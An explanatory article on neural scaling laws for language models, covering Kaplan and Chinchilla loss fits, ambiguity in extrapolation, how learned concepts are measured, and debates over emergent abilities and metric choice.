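# Neural scaling laws and the quality of concepts learned by large language models

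## Power laws, learned concepts and the meanings of quality

A neural scaling law is a curve, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's performance to its scale. Scale can mean the size of the network, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. The best-known laws describe large language models, which are networks that learn to continue text, and the measure of performance is usually an average prediction error. Jared Kaplan's group at OpenAI published such laws in 2020, as did the DeepMind group behind the Chinchilla model in 2022. Developers now use such curves to decide how large a model to train and on how much text.

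A curve for average error doesn't show what the model learned. A network that predicts text well has presumably learned a good deal about grammar, geography and programming languages, and a separate line of research looks for these concepts inside the network. Even if the error follows a law, the concepts may or may not improve as regularly with scale. This is hard to determine because people mean several things when they call a model's grasp of a concept "good".

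### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts; large models have billions of them. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes. A short common word is usually one token, while "photoperiodism" may take several. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) uses the standard approximation $C \approx 6ND$ for a model trained on its text once, where $C$ is compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

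Most scaling laws measure error as next-token loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6. The loss is the average penalty over a large body of text. A loss of 4.0 means the model gave the right token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 1.8%, and a loss of 3.4 means about 3.3%.

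### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

A power law is a relation of the form

$$y = a x^{\alpha}.$$

In a power law $y = ax^{\alpha}$, multiplying $x$ by ten multiplies $y$ by $10^{\alpha}$, whatever the value of $x$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log y = \log a + \alpha \log x$, the equation of a straight line with slope $\alpha$. The points of a power law therefore fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that equal steps along an axis multiply the value by the same factor instead of adding the same amount.

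The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast $y$ changes with $x$. It is negative for an error that falls with scale, though many papers write $x^{-\alpha}$ and quote a positive number. With an exponent of −0.07, increasing the number of parameters tenfold cuts the loss by about 15%, and halving the loss requires about 20,000 times as many parameters.

Taken literally, a falling power law goes to zero. Text does not allow that. After "She opened the", the words "door", "letter" and "window" are all reasonable, and no amount of scale settles which one the writer chose. So researchers often add a constant, the irreducible term or floor:

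$$y = e + a x^{\alpha}.$$

As $x$ grows, $y$ approaches a floor, $e$, and never crosses it. The height of the floor depends on the data. According to *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026), there should be no floor for data that physicists compute from first principles, because such data has no residual uncertainty, but a floor is unavoidable for natural language.

For text, the floor represents the entropy of the source, which is the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face. Nobody can measure this directly, so Barkeshli and colleagues estimated it from the fitted curves. They trained small models on educational web text and on artificial text from simplified generators. The lowest fitted floor was 3.18 for the real text and 5.40 for text in which each token depended only on the one before. The models had only a few layers and saw at most 100 tokens at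 a time, so 3.18 is better read as a rough figure for that set-up than as a constant of English.

### Two curves through the same two points

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model with $N = 10^8$ parameters has a loss $L$ of 4.0 and one with $10^9$ has a loss of 3.4. The pure power law $L = 14.7\,N^{-0.0706}$ passes through both points, and so does $L = 2.0 + 34.7\,N^{-0.1549}$, a power law with a floor of 2.0. Each tenfold increase in $N$ multiplies the whole loss by 0.85 under the pure law, whereas under the law with a floor it multiplies only the part above 2.0, by 0.7.

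| Parameters | Pure power law | Power law with floor 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| $10^9$ | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| $10^{10}$ | 2.89 | 2.98 |
| $10^{11}$ | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| $10^{12}$ | 2.09 | 2.48 |

Both curves fit the data perfectly but predict different losses elsewhere. At $10^{12}$ parameters, the predictions differ by 0.39. The gap looks larger in terms of model size, since the pure law reaches a loss of 2.48 at about 87 billion parameters and the other curve only at a trillion. Training a third model at $10^{10}$ parameters would help distinguish the curves, but their predictions there differ by just 0.09, and ordinary variation between training runs could hide part of that.

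Two points cannot determine the three constants in the example, but real fits with more data have the same problem. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a public family of language models of different sizes that were all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor cut the exponent nearly in half and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger. They point to an exponent of 0.07 in earlier work, also from a fit without a floor, and expect it to be too low for the same reason. With a floor, the loss should bend on logarithmic axes instead of following a straight line. In the table, the slope of the floor curve is −0.071 over the first tenfold step and −0.035 over the last. Subtracting the floor would straighten the line, but this requires knowing the floor very accurately.

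Adding the floor doesn't solve the problem either. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined the usual fitting procedure, which starts a search from many initial guesses and keeps the closest curve it finds. They fitted a law with a floor to each of four published sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as those the procedure found. At 300 times the largest training compute, the resulting curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

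Some of that spread comes from poor searching, since the procedure's answers missed the best achievable fit by between 2% and 180%. But better searching would not remove all of it. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves, both within 1% of the best possible fitting error, whose compute requirements differed by a factor of 74.6 when extrapolated to 300 times the data's range. That is a long extrapolation, though shorter than the thousandfold jump from the second point to the last row of the table above.

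A power law can fit the measured models well and still predict larger ones poorly. Barkeshli and colleagues compare power laws with exponential curves on the same points, and the power law usually fits much better, but this only shows that it describes the measured range better. Testing its predictions requires fitting the curve on smaller models and checking it against a larger one left out of the fit, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also advises.

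*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) ranks functional forms this way, by their error on held-out points at larger scales. A "broken" power law, which joins several power-law segments with smooth bends, gave the best forecast on 75% of the paper's language tasks, while none of the four simpler forms was best on more than 10%. The ranking is not neutral, because the paper was promoting the broken form, which has more constants to adjust. Still, extra constants usually make extrapolation worse when they only fit noise, and here they improved it.

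### Activations, neurons, features and superposition

When a model processes a token, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and most research on learned concepts is about where different texts are located in such spaces.

A neuron is a single number in that list, at a place in the network where the architecture treats each number separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. When researchers change its value, the output shifts towards or away from blue-related words. Such a neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one coherent concept. A neuron that responded equally to "blue" and to closing brackets would be polysemantic. Most neurons in large language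 models seem closer to polysemantic.

In the everyday sense, a concept is a property of text or of the world that people can name, such as truth, grammaticality or being written in JavaScript. Barez and colleagues define the word more broadly, as any distinct and reusable unit of information, so a network may have concepts that people have no words for. The everyday sense is practical for measurement because researchers need labelled examples.

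"Feature" is harder to define. Loosely, it means a pattern in the activations, usually a direction in the activation space, whether or not it matches a concept. In the classic example, each word is represented by a list of numbers. Taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen", as though royalty and gender each had its own direction. Barez and colleagues also require that the pattern both predict the concept and affect the concept's expression in the output.

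In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. It also assumes that concepts which share neurons in small models would get their own in larger ones, which is an empirical claim that could be false.

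A network uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

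Representing five features as the directions of a regular pentagon in a plane causes interference between them. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, a readout of its neighbour shows about 0.31 instead of zero. The network can filter out small false signals like this one, and if features are rarely active together, the errors seldom add up. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so spaces with many dimensions have room for far more of them than a plane does.

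Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic, and it is why researchers build sparse autoencoders, second networks meant to separate overlapping features. But it remains a hypothesis in full-size language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition.

### Four meanings of quality

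A larger model's version of a concept such as "this text is JavaScript" could be better than a smaller model's in at least four ways, and researchers measure them with different experiments.

A larger model's representation of JavaScript could be more *decodable*, meaning that a small classifier (a probe) trained on the model's activations distinguishes JavaScript from other text more accurately on fresh examples. It could be more *separated* from neighbouring concepts, so that the direction for JavaScript overlaps less with the direction for Python. The larger model could *use* the concept more when it produces output. Or the representation could be more *intelligible* to people, so that a description of it better helps them predict what the model will do.

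| Meaning | A typical measure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Accuracy of a probe on examples outside its training set | 0 to 1 |
| Separated | Cosine of the angle between two concepts' directions | −1 to 1, with 0 for no overlap |
| Used by the model | Share of performance lost when researchers remove the pattern | At most 1 |
| Intelligible | Gain in people's rate of correct predictions when they have the explanation | −1 to 1 |

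Barez and colleagues measure use with a score they call necessity, which is one minus the ratio of performance after removal to performance before. If a model completes 90% of JavaScript lines correctly, and 45% once researchers blank out the pattern, the necessity is 0.5. Researchers should also blank out a random pattern of the same size, since damaging any part of a network may hurt its performance. Barez and colleagues also measure sufficiency, the share of performance that survives when only the pattern stays active. Their third measure, specificity, is the share of the total effect that falls on the target, so it reflects separation as well as use. If removing the pattern lowers accuracy by 45 points on JavaScript and 15 on Python, the only control task, specificity is 0.75.

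A learned concept can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. A probe may detect JavaScript from a model's activations with near-perfect accuracy even though the model's later layers don't use that information. Barez and colleagues stress that decodable information need not play any causal role. A model may also depend heavily on a pattern that no person can describe. Until someone measures the other properties in the table, a scaling curve for probe accuracy is therefore evidence only about decodability.

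All four measures have a ceiling, which restricts the laws they can follow. Say a probe's accuracy is 0.80 in a model with $10^8$ parameters and 0.88 in one with $10^9$. A power law through those points multiplies accuracy by 1.1 at each tenfold step, giving 0.97 at $10^{10}$ and an impossible 1.06 at $10^{11}$. The probe's error rate is a better candidate for a power law. It falls from 0.20 to 0.12, a factor of 0.6 per step, which would give an error of 0.04 at $10^{11}$. That value is possible, but as before, testing whether it is right requires a held-out model. Counts, such as the number of features that researchers can extract from a model, have no ceiling, but a larger count doesn't mean that any one concept is better.

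### From average loss to a single concept

A loss law can forecast average loss perfectly without showing which concepts a model has learned, mostly because a single concept can have very little effect on the average. Suppose a concept matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the model's loss on those tokens from 4.0 to 1.0. The average loss falls by 0.0003. In the worked example above, increasing the model from $10^8$ to $10^9$ parameters lowered the average loss by 0.6, which is 2,000 times as much. The loss curve would therefore look the same whether the model learned the concept early, late, suddenly or never.

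*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a fitted power law summarises a range of observations without identifying the mechanism behind them, and that a loss can fall smoothly while a score with a pass mark jumps. Any forecast about concepts must therefore also relate scale or loss to one of the four measures. Establishing that relationship requires measuring the concept in models of several sizes, fitting a curve to the smaller ones, and comparing the curve's prediction with the result for a larger model left out of the fit.

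## Next-token loss: Kaplan and Chinchilla

Power laws have been most reliable for average next-token loss, and the pattern predates current language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used about 50 years of GPU time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each area they trained on increasingly large subsets of one dataset, and error fell as a power law in the amount of data, with exponents mostly between −0.07 and −0.35. Earlier theory had suggested exponents of −0.5 or −1, so real networks gained much less from extra data than expected. Language models gained least, with exponents of −0.06 to −0.09.

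The slope barely depended on the design of the network. Two different designs for predicting words both had an exponent of about −0.066, and a slightly worse design only shifted the curve up. The slope did depend on the error measure. For the same image classifiers, the exponent was −0.31 when only the network's first guess counted and −0.49 when the right label could be anywhere in its top five. So an exponent found with one measure may not hold for another, even when the networks and data are the same.

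### Kaplan's three power laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment on transformers, the network design behind most large language models since. Their smallest model had 768 parameters and their largest had 1.5 billion. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They fitted separate power laws for parameters, data and compute. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the exponents of these laws.

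| Quantity increased | Exponent | Change in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | −16% | about 9,100 times |
| Tokens of data | −0.095 | −20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | −0.050 | −11% | about 1 million times |

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$, so a loss of 3.00 should fall to about 2.52. Each row assumes that nothing else limits the model. The compute row also assumes that compute is split optimally between model size and data.

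The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Power laws also fitted the loss much better than logarithmic curves did. Kaplan and colleagues left their largest models, which they had not fully trained, out of the parameter fit, and they report that the trend still extrapolated well. This is encouraging evidence that the trend can predict the loss of larger models, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

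Kaplan and colleagues' laws set no lower limit above zero on the loss, though they knew that the curves had to level off. They also found a point where their equations contradict each other. On the path they recommended, data grows slowly with compute, so the loss predicted from compute eventually drops below the lowest loss that so little data should allow. The two predictions cross at around $10^{12}$ parameters and $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten. That seemed many orders of magnitude away in 2020, but the following year DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

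### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor and gave size and data a term each:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Their constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor. The second term is the loss added by having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens. They fitted the law to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

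The two laws nearly agree over the range of model sizes that Kaplan's group trained. With unlimited data, loss falls by 17% between 100 million and a billion parameters under Hoffmann's law, and by 16% under Kaplan's. Between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters, Kaplan's law still gives a 16% drop, but Hoffmann's gives less than 3%, because most of the remaining loss is the floor, which adding parameters can't reduce.

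### Splitting a compute budget

Developers mostly wanted to know how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Since $C \approx 6ND$, choosing a model size for a given budget fixes the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues picked nine budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each. A model that is too small has too little capacity, and one that is too large uses up the budget after too few tokens, so loss falls and then rises as size increases. They fitted a parabola to the curve for each budget and took its lowest point as the best size.

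A power law fitted to the nine lowest points gave a best model size proportional to $C^{0.49}$ and a best number of training tokens proportional to $C^{0.51}$, where $C$ is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text. At the compute budgets of the time, this meant about 20 tokens per parameter.

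The same answer should follow from the formula. Along a line of constant compute, the loss is lowest where

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}},$$

because at that point a 1% larger model saves as much loss as 1% less data costs. Solving for $N$ gives a best size proportional to $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, an exponent of 0.46 with the original constants. A third method, which picked the lowest loss at each level of compute from the training curves, gave 0.50. The parabolas are not above suspicion either: Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in such fits.

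Kaplan's group had estimated that model size should grow as compute to the power 0.73, so with ten times the compute, a model should be 5.4 times larger but train on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd because data has the larger exponent in the table above. The two results are consistent because larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, and Kaplan's efficient runs stop long before a model has learned all it can from its text. Several developers then trained very large models, including GPT-3 and Gopher, on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

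Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. Developers normally shrink it over a run, and the last small adjustments lower the loss noticeably. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for all its models, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This made training on less data look less effective than it is. Their other reason is that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship between compute and the lowest achievable loss bends slightly as models grow.

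The groups also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because this gave a cleaner trend, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. Embeddings are a small share of a large model's parameters, but in one of Kaplan's smallest models, with two layers of width 128, they hold about 6.4 million parameters, compared with 0.4 million in everything Kaplan counted. Because this discrepancy shrinks as models grow, it will change the fitted exponent, but neither group worked out how much of the gap it explains.

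Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by extrapolating to Gopher's compute budget, nearly 200 times the largest in their sweeps. The best model at that budget should have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a collection of test texts from varied sources. This was a real test, on a larger model than those used in the fit. But it tested the recommended size more than the predicted loss, and it compared only one pair of large runs. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and in smaller models that change alone lowered the loss.

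### How far the constants moved

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce the formula. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a published chart. The position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They refitted the law to 240 of these points.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
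|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| $A$ | 406 | 482 (125) |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| $B$ | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The parameter term hardly changed, but the floor and the data term did. Rounding caused part of the discrepancy. Hoffmann and colleagues printed $\beta$ as 0.28 when their value was 0.2849, which inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. They also averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of summing them, so their search for the best constants stopped too early. Stopping early also explains their strangely narrow error bars. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such narrow error bars would require about 600,000 training runs.

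For Chinchilla's own size and data, the original constants give a loss of 1.92 and the new ones 1.97, which is fairly close. The two versions differ more on how much additional data would help. Unlimited data would lower the loss by another 0.14 with the original constants but by only 0.08 with the new ones, a difference of almost a factor of two.

The repaired formula agrees with the other two methods. At Chinchilla's scale, the old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The ratio is still very uncertain for budgets of $10^{26}$ operations or more, where Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their fit. They also excluded five odd-looking runs that had very little data for their model size. Including those runs raises the loss floor from 1.82 to 1.89.

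The form of Chinchilla's equation may also need improvement. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a newer formula on the Farseer training runs. Chinchilla's form accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error on the farthest extrapolations was about three times its error inside the fitted range. The newer formula roughly halved the error inside that range but barely improved the farthest extrapolations.

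### Other texts, other recipes and hidden bends

A loss law describes one training recipe and one kind of test text. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages, the loss fell with almost the same exponent, but its overall level differed. That level also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens, so losses per token aren't comparable between models that split it differently. The advice on model size held up fairly well on other training data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their sweeps on another web collection and on computer code, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 for the best size. But they drew all their conclusions from runs that made less than one full pass through the dataset, so their evidence doesn't cover developers who run out of text and repeat it.

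Bends are harder to guard against. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* gives a formula for them, which for a single bend is

$$y = a + b x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}.$$

When $x$ is far below $d$, the bracket is nearly 1, leaving an ordinary power law with floor $a$. Far above $d$, the exponent changes from $-c_0$ to $-(c_0 + c_1)$. The constant $f$ controls how gradual the change is, and small values give a sharp corner.

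Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a sharp bend lies at $d = 10^{10}$ parameters, with $c_1 = 0.1$ and $f = 0.25$. The bend lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 37% at $10^{12}$ parameters, but by only 0.00025% at $10^9$. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting values, so no experiment on billion-parameter models could detect this bend. A gentler bend, with $f = 1$, would lower the same part of the loss by about 1% at $10^9$ parameters, which is about the smallest change that repeated runs could detect.

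Extra constants don't solve this problem, because points far below a sharp bend contain almost no information about where it is. The paper's plots mostly cover the area around one bend that could already be located from the smaller models' results, so its good forecasting record is weak evidence about bends beyond the data. Real curves do have bends, as Hestness and colleagues found with image classifiers. Classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per class did little better than guessing, and the power law began only above that number.

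### What the average hides

Average loss is a weighted sum. If predictions of kind $k$ make up a share $p_k$ of the text and have loss $L_k$, then

$$L = \sum_k p_k L_k.$$

A smooth curve for $L$ restricts only the total. One $L_k$ can stay flat, drop suddenly or rise, as long as the others make up for it. In some theories of why the power law holds, the smooth total is made up of many sudden steps.

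Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss separately at each position in the text. Larger models did better at every position except the first, where there is no earlier text to use. On the first few tokens, fairly small models trained on passages of only 8 tokens could beat the largest models trained on passages of the usual length, since the small models had nothing else to learn.

A sudden drop is easy to miss in the average loss. In the earlier example, learning a concept that matters for one token in 10,000 changes the average by far less than the variation between random starts. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

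Chinchilla improved on Gopher unevenly. Its loss per byte of text was 16% lower than Gopher's on old books from Project Gutenberg but only 3% lower on mathematics problems. Chinchilla was trained on more text, so some of the test passages may have been in its training data. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, its average accuracy was 67.6%, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, though some of those differences may be due to chance. The text it produced without a prompt was about as toxic as Gopher's, with a mean toxicity score of 0.087 against 0.081.

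All these laws concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. Developers now get much of their improvement from later steps. In post-training they adjust the model using sample answers, human ratings or problems whose solutions a program can check, and reasoning models also write out long working before they answer. Neither method is meant to lower loss on web text, and Chinchilla's formula has no term for either. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model. If the estimate is right, a forecast from training compute alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

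## Abilities that appear suddenly: arithmetic and BIG-Bench

A model family's average loss can fall predictably while its score on one task stays near zero through several model sizes and then rises sharply. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described this pattern in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that developers can predict the loss on a broad range of text, but not which specific abilities a model will have. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than any single day. A single task, like the rare concept in the earlier example, has little weight in the average.

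A clear example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI published in 2020. Every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%, which could not have been predicted from the smaller models' scores.

### What Wei and colleagues called emergent

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have missed it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale, then rises well above chance. Many of their examples come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Most of the examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes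 a few solved examples and the model gets no further training on the task.

| Task | Model family | Size at which the ability appeared | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| MMLU exam questions, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
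| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. According to Ganguli and colleagues, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model scored 60%.

One failed forecast concerned Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without that change, simply by being larger.

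The sizes in the table depend on how the models were trained. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion scored above chance. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. Following written instructions seemed to need 68 billion parameters until another group achieved something similar with 11 billion.

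Calling an ability emergent can mean that performance changes abruptly with scale, that nobody could have predicted the change from smaller models, or that the larger model works in a new way internally. Any of these can be true without the others. Water, for instance, freezes abruptly but at a known temperature. The curves that Wei and colleagues collected are direct evidence of abruptness, at least in the scores. They are weaker evidence of unpredictability, since they show that one simple forecasting method fails, and they provide almost no evidence about what happens inside the models.

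### How a metric can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Arithmetic tests usually use exact match, which gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it gets an answer of $K$ tokens entirely right with probability

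$$p^K.$$

Say that $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over a series of larger models.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens out of five | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.12 |

From each model to the next, the number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount, but exact-match accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 0.03 to 0.59, with almost half the gain in the last step. If the answer were 20 tokens long, the first four models would all appear unable to do the task.

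This works just as well when the loss follows a power law. If the loss per answer token is $(c/N)^{\alpha}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, the exact-match score is $\exp(-K(c/N)^{\alpha})$. An answer twice as long then needs half the loss per token to reach the same score, which would help explain why GPT-3 needed more parameters for longer sums. (Longer sums also involve more carrying, so length isn't the only difference.)

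The same reasoning makes GPT-3's jump on three-digit sums look gentler. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies per digit of 22%, 43% and 93%. The improvement is still large, but much of its apparent suddenness comes from the gap in model sizes, since OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced exact match with token edit distance, which counts the tokens that have to change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also kept exact match but used many more test questions, and found that the smaller models scored slightly above zero. This is easy to miss with a short test, because a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts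 will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than nine in ten of the BIG-Bench abilities annotated as emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Like exact match, the multiple-choice grade gives no partial credit. A model gets full credit if it assigns the highest probability to the right option and none otherwise.

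In tests on vision models, they instead produced jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress small photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when they counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen threshold, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every character in a set correctly.

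These experiments are strong evidence that a metric can create an abrupt curve, and the choice of metric probably explains most of the abruptness in arithmetic. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the "mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The experiments don't support "only", because they cover a few tasks and don't show that the metric is always the cause.

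Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance, but they could not use that improvement to predict at what scale the scores would rise. They also pointed out that the lack of partial credit doesn't fully explain the jumps, because they occur on classification tasks too.

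A smooth metric does not always measure what people care about. Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, acknowledges the evidence that softer metrics smooth many curves. But someone who uses a model to add up invoices needs the exact total. A total with four of its five digits correct is useless to that person, so the jump in exact match is real for them. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a way to anticipate the jump, provided that someone measures the accuracy per token in smaller models and it improves regularly.

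### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps that remained under a softer metric. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted test scores against training loss instead of size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On 8 of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam test called C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

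If an ability appears at a particular loss, the scaling curve can be used to predict the model size at which it will appear, but a small error in the loss threshold causes a large error in the predicted size. On the invented curve with a floor from the first section, $L = 2.0 + 34.7\,N^{-0.1549}$, an ability with a threshold of 3.0 would appear at about 9 billion parameters, while one with a threshold of 2.9 would need 17 billion.

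To check whether accuracy had caused the flat stretch, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave the right option. This measure is continuous, and it also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. They also used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, summed over the options. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as the metric argument would suggest. But a predictor that gives every option 25% gets

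$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75,$$

while one that puts all its confidence in an option chosen at random gets 1.5 on average. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less sure of itself, without learning any answers. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

That is good evidence that a pass mark did not cause the flat stretch on these two exams. It is less clear that the models' knowledge suddenly began to improve, because both exams are multiple-choice and models have to learn the separate skill of answering by naming an option. But scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, which counts against this explanation. Du and colleagues think the two exams are simply harder than RACE.

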